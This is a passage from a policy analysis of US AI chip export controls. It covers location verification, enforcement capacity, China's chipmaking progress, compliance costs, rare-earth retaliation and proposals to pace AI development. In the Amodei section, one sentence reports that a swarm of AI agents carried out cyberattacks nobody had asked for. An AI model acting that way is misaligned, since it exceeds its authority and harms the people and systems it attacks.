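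Singapore was more accommodating. Its government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Host governments' attitudes matter because American officials need their help to inspect a warehouse. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questions the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and whether BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. Smugglers who used Malaysia can move to a country outside the five.

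### Checking where the chips are

Supporters of location checks want a way to verify where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance between the two. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delays. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

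The Chip Security Act would require such checks on advanced chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the added functions would create vulnerabilities in chips that the United States and its allies rely on. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products, and a buyer who suspects any of these may turn to another supplier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require a kill switch or anything else that hinders how a chip works.

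That answers the complaint about kill switches but not the narrower complaint, since any new code in a chip's control software can contain flaws. The added cost is probably modest for a software check and higher for regular inspections. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early draft, would have accepted either, as well as certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips.

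Location checks would have helped with Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, but if thousands stopped responding, inspectors would know where to look without waiting for an audit. The checks would not help with renting, because a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rents is still at the location its owner reported.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In July 2026 senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports. In early December, chipmakers still had no legal duty to verify locations.

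### Checking customers and paying for inspectors

Enforcing the rules on rented chips requires checks on customers. Supporters argue that a cloud company knows who pays its bills and can easily spot large customers. Renting 758 H100s, for example, would cost about $13 million a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The November rule already expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. Operators object to the expense and to the difficulty of tracing a customer's ultimate parent through several countries. They may also need to see confidential business information that a customer doesn't want to reveal. Checks should work fairly well against Alibaba renting under its own name, but much less well against a new Singaporean company with undisclosed backers.

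Officials also have to investigate the false answers. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the bureau's budget from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal 2026, which is about a twentieth of the value of the chips that Megaspeed alone bought. The budget has to cover licensing as well as enforcement worldwide.

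More staff would pose no security risk to the chips, and exporters who complain about slow licences would welcome extra licensing officers. BIS already has the power to hire, but Congress has to approve the money each year. Until BIS has more inspectors, the rules will depend heavily on large sellers complying because they fear what they could lose. That fear stopped Nvidia's shipments within days, but a shell company set up for a single order has little to lose.

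## Will the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The third premise behind chip controls is that China cannot soon replace the restricted chips with its own. Many critics think the controls speed up that replacement, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Much depends on how much progress Chinese chip factories can make without foreign machines, which the United States and its allies also restrict.

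### Making an advanced chip

Engineers design a chip with specialised software, and a factory builds it on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A photolithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch material away or add it. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, tests the wafer, cuts it into separate chips and packages the ones that work. Finer patterns leave room for more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Making the lines 30% narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026).

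Lithography is the tightest bottleneck. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Chinese factories rely on an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light. The factories can still print very fine lines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, but each extra exposure adds machine time and another chance of a defect.

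Defects lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC is China's most advanced contract chipmaker. According to a 2026 Asia Society essay, its 5-nanometre-class process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. If the extra cost is per wafer, as seems likely, each working chip costs SMIC more than four times as much as it costs TSMC. Press reports gave almost the same figures in early 2024, so the essay's figures may be out of date. Beijing can subsidise the cost, but a low yield also limits quantity, since SMIC would need about three times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working chips.

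An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, and a factory has to join the memory and the processor in one package. The Asia Society essay says Chinese suppliers cannot provide enough high-bandwidth memory or packaging to keep pace with the United States.

### Why controls on machines need allies

American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the machines used in chip factories. But lithography machines come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the American toolmakers. If only the United States restricted exports, Chinese factories could buy many of their machines from companies in allied countries.

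In July 2019 the first Trump administration therefore persuaded the Dutch to cancel the licence for an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered, as Gregory Allen recounts in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment much more broadly. The Netherlands and Japan then tightened their own rules, though not to exactly the same limits.

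Washington can also apply its rules abroad. The foreign direct product rule covers some foreign-made chips and chipmaking machines. According to ICLE, a US law and economics research centre, Allen thinks the 2024 version of the rules could cover "all of the SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] made by any company on Earth". Separate rules stop Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China.

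If the rules don't cover equipment made abroad, companies can avoid them by moving production. Allen found that in 2016 the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. By 2024 the ratio had risen to 3.1, because the companies were shipping more from factories outside the United States. People in the industry told him that much of the shift began as a legal way around the controls.

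A control on chipmaking machines takes longer to work than a control on chips. If the United States blocks 10,000 H200s, Chinese developers have 10,000 fewer chips at once. If the Dutch block a lithography machine, China loses no chips until the machine would have started running, but it then loses the chips the machine could have made over many years. Machines are also easier to control. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025) notes that they are built in small numbers, heavy, and hard to transport, install and maintain. A smuggler can hide a few thousand chips inside ordinary servers, but a lithography machine is hard to hide and of little use without specialists to install it.

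Chinese factories prepared for the controls by buying early. Allen found that as the rules tightened, the leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive expected Chinese orders to fall because customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought. Most of these purchases were legal, since the controls still allow sales of older machines. The controls kept the most advanced machines out of China, but Chinese factories still acquired a large stock of older equipment, some of which can also help make advanced chips.

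### What China can make

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese capacity for older chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the global total. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that SMIC's total capacity reached about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. That figure is in eight-inch wafers and covers chips of every kind, so it doesn't show how many AI processors SMIC can make.

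Estimates of AI chip production are scarcer and older. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Other forecasts were several times higher, partly because analysts disagreed about whether to count chips Huawei had assembled from foreign parts. According to the 2025 CSIS paper on the limits of controls, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a packaged chip. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so Huawei could assemble up to a million 910Cs without using a Chinese factory to make the processors. Huawei's sales in that period are therefore weak evidence of SMIC's abilities.

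The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would exceed China's own production until 2028 or 2029, which implies that domestic output is still small. American customers alone received several times that much compute in 2026, if the world's stock kept growing at the rate Stanford reported.

Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. By Huawei's specifications, the 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,000, about three-quarters that of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a TPP above 30,000. The 950PR, which Huawei announced in September 2025 for release in early 2026, has a TPP of about 8,000. The lower figure may partly reflect a choice, since the chip is mainly for running models, but Huawei probably wouldn't have announced a successor with a third less processing power if it could easily get better chips.

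Speed per chip matters less for running models than for training them, because an operator can link more chips and spend more on electricity. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao say Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of the work of running large models, and the gap with the H200 is narrowing. Open-source software now lets developers run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. Global Times has an interest in calling this a success, but even its experts expect the gap between the top Chinese and American models to persist.

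ChangXin Memory Technologies' share of the world market for ordinary memory rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years, according to the 2025 CSIS paper. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because the manufacturer has to connect the stacked chips vertically. Huawei said in 2025 that its 950 series would use its own high-bandwidth memory. That would reduce its dependence on South Korean suppliers, but only if it can make enough.

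Progress on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the hardest to judge. In December 2025 Reuters described a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype still has to be developed into a machine reliable enough to run day and night in a factory. In November 2026 one of Tao's experts, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

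### The backfire argument

Critics who expect the controls to backfire rely on a chain of three claims:

1. When foreign chips are unavailable, Chinese companies have to buy from Chinese suppliers, whose sales are then guaranteed.
2. Those sales pay for research and give the suppliers practice, so their chips and machines get better.
3. Eventually China no longer needs foreign technology, and the United States loses both a market and a source of leverage.

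People who think the controls will speed up China's chip industry often cite Huawei. The first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology in 2019, and by 2024 it was selling phones with advanced chips made by SMIC. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the controls are "boomeranging". ASML, which would lose sales under tighter rules, also argues that blocking chip equipment exports to China would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

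There is good evidence for the claim about demand. In 2018 the United States barred sales of American chips to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC yet, but it feared future ones. Lifting the controls now would probably not bring these customers back, because Washington could always reimpose the controls.

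Defenders reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before 2018. A 2006 plan had already called for it. In September 2015, an official road map for the *Made in China 2025* programme called for Chinese suppliers to provide 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips and build an immersion DUV machine by 2025, and to build an EUV machine by 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, the year before the broad controls.

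China's government already wanted a strong domestic chip industry before the controls, though the controls may have made it pursue that goal harder. Without them, Chinese companies would have had subsidies, foreign machines, and advice from the foreign engineers who help customers run those machines. CSIS gives solar panels and electric cars as examples of what can happen in that situation. The United States did not restrict exports in either industry, and Tesla trained many of its Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies now dominate solar manufacturing and compete strongly in cars. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, similarly argues in an AI Frontiers essay that with open access to tools, SMIC would probably have become a larger maker of advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC.

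Chinese toolmakers had only a small share of their home market by 2023. Allen puts it at 9.6%, while the research firm Bernstein estimates 15%. Bernstein also expected China to beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he wants more than 70% self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain by 2028. The security analyst Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that this timeline is "not credible for leading-edge semiconductors".

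The argument that controls backfire is weakest where it assumes that more sales lead to better products. If Huawei can already sell every AI chip SMIC makes, a ban on Nvidia chips lengthens the queue for Huawei's and may let it charge more, but SMIC can't make more without more machines or a better yield. Beijing also creates much of the demand. It kept most of the H200s that Washington approved out of the mainland, so Chinese suppliers would have had a protected market even under a looser American policy. The argument is stronger for older chips and simpler machines, because Chinese companies can expand production of these quickly.

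### What economists have measured

Pinelopi Goldberg, the Clark Center panellist whose research ended her scepticism about the controls, studies how chipmakers learn from experience. She and her colleagues analysed the prices that chip designers paid factories for wafers between 2004 and 2019. Their main estimate is that production costs fall by about 22% each time a factory doubles its total output to date.

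This supports the backfire argument up to a point, because a Chinese factory with more orders should become cheaper to run per chip. But SMIC may have far to go. If a working chip costs SMIC a little over four times as much as TSMC, a 22% learning rate would close the gap after SMIC's accumulated output doubled about six times, to 64 times its current level, and only if TSMC stopped improving. The result depends heavily on the learning rate. Preliminary estimates in *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025) ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on whether the model also counted experience with other technologies and at factories in other countries. At 44%, SMIC would need about six times the accumulated output. At 10%, it would need about 14 doublings, or more than 15,000 times the output, so it would never catch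 up through practice alone.

Goldberg and colleagues' historical finding is more relevant to the controls. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Every major chipmaking country subsidised its industry, and China's subsidies were not unusual for the size of its market. But Taiwan and South Korea, as American allies, could get foreign technology through investment, licences and joint research. China had less access, which Goldberg's team thinks explains why similar policies have not taken it to the frontier.

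This makes it plausible that cutting off technology slows a country down, but it does not directly test the 2022 controls, because the price data stop in 2019. China also has a larger home market than Taiwan or South Korea had when they started, and its factories already have thousands of foreign machines. No country has built its chip industry alone, but few with China's resources have had to try.

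Studies of individual companies have had mixed results. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a 2007 US rule on products with possible military uses. They compared Chinese companies affected by the rule with others whose products it narrowly excluded. The affected companies imported much less of the controlled goods, raised their research spending by 49% and filed 41% more patents. They also filed more patents on unrelated topics, so they seem to have become more innovative in general.

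*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, using data from 2015 to 2022. It found no increase in research spending, either in total or relative to company size. One possible reason the result differs from that for the 2007 rule is that a listed company loses many suppliers and research partners at once, while the 2007 rule took away particular products that a company could try to replace.

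China is clearly trying to build its own chip industry, but research spending and patents measure that effort rather than its results. A company can file 41% more patents and still be unable to build an EUV machine. Allen's figures for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers also show no jump in research spending after 2022. Spending had grown very fast since 2015, and the growth slowed somewhat after 2021. He suggests that Chinese interest in domestic tools had already neared its limit, while the new rules made foreign parts and expertise harder to get. But he notes that the figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may matter most.

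### Chips or machines?

Many analysts would sell China chips but withhold the machines used to make them. They reason that Huawei loses customers if Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, and that SMIC struggles to make Huawei's chips if it can't buy advanced machines. The MIT economist David Autor told the Clark Center that the key restrictions are on ASML's lithography equipment and on chip-design software, "not the sale of chips per se". The United States had already lifted limits on design software in July 2025, in a deal over rare earths and other minerals, according to Electronics360.

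This approach depends on Beijing letting its companies buy the American chips, which it mostly hasn't done. It also gives Chinese developers more compute now in return for a weaker Chinese chip industry later. According to Asia Society's essay, H200 sales would even free Huawei's scarce chips for export.

Others trust the controls on chips more than those on chipmaking. ChinaTalk, writing at the end of the Biden administration, praised the limits on AI chips but thought the measures against Chinese chipmaking were failing to slow it. Stockpiles and gaps between allied rules make this position reasonable. A ban on chips can reduce China's supply within months, but Chinese chipmakers can keep using the machines they already have after a ban on new ones.

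The choice depends partly on when AI will become most dangerous. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* asks whether AI that transforms the economy and warfare will arrive in two or three years or take a decade or more. Someone who expects it by 2029 should care most about how many chips China has now, and can accept some risk of a stronger Huawei in 2035. For someone who expects it later, the strength of China's chip industry matters more, and so does the argument that controls will backfire by speeding up its growth. Some people want to limit both chips and chipmaking machines because each control covers a weakness in the other. Limits on chips create demand for Chinese-made ones, and limits on machines keep Chinese factories from fully meeting that demand.

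### Foundries and the MATCH Act

A Chinese company can get around both kinds of control by designing its own chip and having a foreign factory make it, as Huawei did with TSMC. Such a chip is presumed to fall under the strictest controls, and the rule of November 2026 gives factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption unless the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved or authorised the designer. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, and the rule also covers companies that package and test chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau had given chip designers in allied countries until the end of 2026 to meet a related requirement. These provisions push Chinese designers towards SMIC, but they also deny Huawei the better chips that TSMC had been supplying.

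The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would tighten the controls on machines. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that the bill would restrict immersion DUV machines and support for equipment that Chinese factories already have. Allies would get 150 days to align their own rules. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a hostile account from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

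The limits on servicing matter most because lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance. Without them, Chinese factories could gradually lose some of the capacity they gained by buying machines early. But they could take parts from unused machines, hire experienced engineers or learn to make the parts themselves, and nobody knows how well they would manage.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on such controls. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, so the objection is partly commercial. But the US government also needs the Dutch government's cooperation to enforce the rules, because ASML's engineers and spare parts are mostly outside the United States.

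On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might be delayed until the next year. The negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released that evening, included it anyway, along with the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the package.

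## What chip controls cost and what they could be traded for

The fourth premise in the case for chip controls is that any delay they cause to Chinese AI is worth the cost. Costs are easier to count than benefits, because blocked sales have prices, unlike cyberattacks that never happened. But the published cost estimates measure very different things, and none covers the current controls as a whole.

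### What American companies lose

Federal Reserve economists estimated the cost from share prices using an event study, which compares how a company's shares moved after an announcement with how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. The difference shows how much future profit investors think the company has lost. According to Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, chip controls cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion, and Chinese customers turned to suppliers elsewhere. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes New York Fed research on controls in all industries since 1997, which also found lower profits, employment and bank lending. If the $150 billion estimate comes from that research, part of it may reflect losses in other industries.

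The figure is a one-time estimate of all future profits, so it shouldn't be counted again each year. Nvidia alone lost nearly four times as much market value in one day in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. Investors can also be wrong, and in 2022 few knew how fast demand for AI chips would grow.

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* models what would happen if American chipmakers lost some or all of their sales to China. Chinese customers bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, about half of them ($77 billion) from American companies. The American industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on research and development, so ITIF assumes each lost dollar of sales reduces that spending by 17.7 cents.

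| Share of Chinese sales lost | Revenue lost in first year | Research spending lost | Industry jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (full decoupling) | $77 billion | $14 billion | Over 80,000 |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion | Over 40,000 |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion | About 20,000 |
| 10% (more Entity List bans) | $8 billion | $1 billion | Over 8,000 |

Full decoupling is hypothetical. The $77 billion includes memory chips, sensors and other parts that most Chinese companies may still buy. The model starts from 2024, when the Biden administration's controls had been in force for two years, so it estimates the cost of going further than those controls. It does not count sales to other buyers of the chips that China would have bought.

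CSIS examined whether the controls had hurt research. It divided the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares into those affected by controls and the rest, based on what their managers told investors. In the two years after the October 2022 rules, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% in both groups.

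Without the 2022 controls, the affected companies' research spending might have risen by more than 68%. These companies sell AI chips or the machines to make them, and CSIS acknowledges that their market was growing unusually fast. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the warning that losing Chinese sales would force them to cut research.

*US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth) reports that export controls and sanctions had affected nearly half of the 175 companies that answered the US-China Business Council's 2026 member survey. About 61% of the affected companies, or roughly 50, had lost sales to Chinese competitors, up five percentage points from 2025. About as many had lost sales because of US tariffs. The survey covers many industries and counts companies instead of dollars, so a firm that lost one small order counts as much as Nvidia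 would.

The council's members pay for its work and mostly want easier access to China. Even so, its president, Sean Stein, said the lesson was that export controls should be better targeted, not that they are unimportant. ITIF and CSIS both accept donations from technology companies and others, yet reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Federal Reserve economists had no commercial stake in the result.

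### When other buyers are waiting

The AI boom has made the controls cheaper for American companies. If Nvidia can sell every advanced chip that TSMC makes for it, it can sell Microsoft the chips it can't sell Alibaba, and it loses only whatever extra Alibaba would have paid. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales reflects this scarcity by forbidding exports that would delay American orders.

Bloomfield and Gordon accept that lost Chinese sales may not reduce output while factories are full, but they argue that those sales still matter for long-term plans, because companies invest more in research when they expect a bigger market. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. Strong demand from other buyers also doesn't help with products designed for China, such as Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, largely for chips and parts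 it could not easily use elsewhere.

The cost also affects how long the controls last. In 1960 the US government paid for 65% of the country's research and was a major customer for new technology, so it could forbid sales to the Soviet bloc without alienating the companies it relied on. By 2024 its share of research spending had fallen to 19%, and chip companies had much more reason to lobby against controls. Bloomfield and Gordon would combine stricter controls with tax credits for research in the affected industries. Critics can fairly call this a handout to some of the world's richest companies, though a credit tied to new research would at least fund work that the controls might otherwise reduce.

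Whether the benefits exceed these costs depends on how much danger the controls prevent. Suppose the controls cost $19 billion a year, the lost revenue in ITIF's 25% case. That overstates the loss to the country, because revenue isn't profit and the engineers could make something else. The controls would cover that cost if they removed a 2% annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If they removed only a 0.1% chance, they would be worth about $1 billion a year. No study has measured how much they reduce the risk, so people who agree on the costs can still disagree about the policy.

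### What allies give up

ITIF's model also shows why allies hesitate to join the controls. If American companies alone lost the Chinese market, companies in South Korea, the EU, Taiwan and Japan would take over about $62 billion of the $77 billion in sales, and Chinese companies only $9 billion. It divides the lost sales by existing market shares and assumes that Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign suppliers. The model probably understates how much business Chinese companies would win. Still, an ally that joins gives up its own sales and the chance to replace American suppliers.

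*Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes how the United States persuaded Japan in 2023 to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China after those sales had surged. Some Japanese politicians and executives feared that the restrictions would provoke Beijing and hurt companies that depended on Chinese customers. Park argues that the United States has to acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allies to keep cooperating.

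The offset could be money or better access to American technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a version of such access, in which a coalition of democracies would freely share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. This would help a country that wants to build data centres more than it would help Tokyo Electron or ASML, which need customers for their machines. Park also notes that reports of disputes inside the Trump administration over Nvidia's sales to China have made US policy look less credible. A Japanese minister who has angered domestic companies by restricting their exports will find it hard to defend the decision if Washington then lets Nvidia sell to China.

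### Rare earths and the trade truce

China can also retaliate. In 2023 it banned the American memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and Micron now plans to stop supplying server chips in China. Rare earths give China much more leverage. Manufacturers need them for the magnets in cars, missiles and factory machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within weeks some carmakers had to halt production. That October, ten days after the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, China announced controls on more rare earths. It also announced controls on foreign-made products containing even small amounts of them, much as the foreign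 direct product rule covers chips made abroad.

Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls but kept those from April. The United States suspended its new ownership rule and lowered some tariffs. Washington had therefore traded an export control for relief from China's retaliation. It had made similar deals in summer 2025, when it eased limits on H20 chips and design software. China did not accept a limit on its own AI or armed forces in any of these exchanges.

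The truce still held in late 2026, but only on a short extension. Fitzgerald (2026) reported the extension on 9 November in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. Ten days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for the third time that year. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their earlier meetings had produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff cuts, a promise to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

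The Shenzhen summit added little on trade or chips. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings. However, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up basic AI safeguards.

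The meeting went ahead even though the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued its rule on rented chips only days before. Beijing was apparently willing to tolerate some tightening, at least for the moment. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new rule among the threats to the détente, and because the truce is due to expire in January, China could retaliate without breaking it.

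Not all of this is a result of chip controls. China imposed its April restrictions in response to tariffs, and it might restrict minerals in a trade war even if Nvidia could sell freely. The threat should also weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, though the experts CSIS surveyed disagreed about how long that will take.

### Two theories of leverage

Jensen Huang and David Sacks want to sell chips to China partly to keep it dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write programs with Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving those programs to Huawei chips takes time and money. Sales also deprive Huawei of customers. By this argument, Washington has influence over Chinese AI as long as Chinese companies run it on American technology.

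People who would withhold the chips reply that dependence is useful only if the supplier is prepared to cut the supply, and that threatening to do so gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, as the memory maker YMTC did. They also point out that if the United States sold China a million H200s and then stopped, China could still use those chips for as long as they worked.

Renting out chips gives the supplier more control than selling them, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes. Rhodium Group tests a deal that lets Chinese developers rent computing power from large American cloud companies, and compares it with strict enforcement of chip controls, including an end to H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use in each case.

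| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang is right that strict controls would make China build chips fast, while access to American chips would keep Chinese production growing slowly. In these scenarios, the gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States the larger lead in 2027, while rentals would bring in more revenue and preserve some influence. If controls sped up Chinese chipmaking less than Huang expects, strict enforcement would leave the larger gap in 2030 too.

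Beijing's own restrictions are a problem for the dependence argument. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the H20, and later did much the same with the H200. China's leaders seem to understand the strategy and are willing to give up computing power to defeat it. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing gives up American chips for self-reliance, while Washington's hawks give up Chinese revenue.

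The same restrictions weaken the case for withholding chips as a bargaining tool, since Beijing won't offer much for chips it already keeps out. But withholding chips simply to deny China compute works whether or not Beijing wants them. Rented compute and chipmaking machines are probably better bargaining tools, since Chinese companies have eagerly sought both and Beijing has allowed them to use Nvidia hardware abroad.

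### Trading controls without losing credibility

A government that calls a control vital to national security and then drops it in exchange for magnets or soybean sales makes its next control less credible. China learns that retaliation works, and companies learn to wait for the policy to change. But if the United States will never lift a control, China gains nothing by meeting U.S. demands.

The danger is smaller when China's concession serves the same purpose as the control. If the United States restricts chips because it fears Chinese military AI, relaxing the limits in return for checks on military AI is much more consistent with that purpose than relaxing them in return for farm purchases. Moving in stages would also help. Washington could allow chip rentals for a year at a time and end them if China broke the deal, whereas it couldn't recall chips already sold.

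*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a 2026 article by Salib and Simon Goldstein, applies this idea to the speed of AI development. They argue that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of holding back Chinese AI to get both countries to slow down. The plan requires Washington to accept a real chance that China will catch up, which many supporters of the controls would refuse to do.

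### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a different proposal in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies should slow, but not stop, the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks a delay of even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

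Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order. Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them and might gain military dominance.

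Chip controls could lengthen the US lead over China. Epoch AI put the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. To gain more time, the United States would have to slow China by agreement or by restricting its compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also backs the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from all three.

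Others think the United States could slow down by more than its lead in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one. As AI takes over more research, that advantage might let the United States make up the lost progress quickly. Parrack's argument depends on the chip controls, and he considers what would happen if they failed or if China pooled its compute while American companies did not pool theirs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. The more China relies on this kind of learning, called distillation, the less the United States would lose by slowing down first.

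Bauschard objects that Amodei doesn't say what China would lead in, or how a better model would turn into military dominance without the factories, energy and engineers to support it. A large American lead might also frighten Beijing into acting, for example against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent. In that case controls would increase the risk of war even if they worked as intended.

### Do the controls destroy trust?

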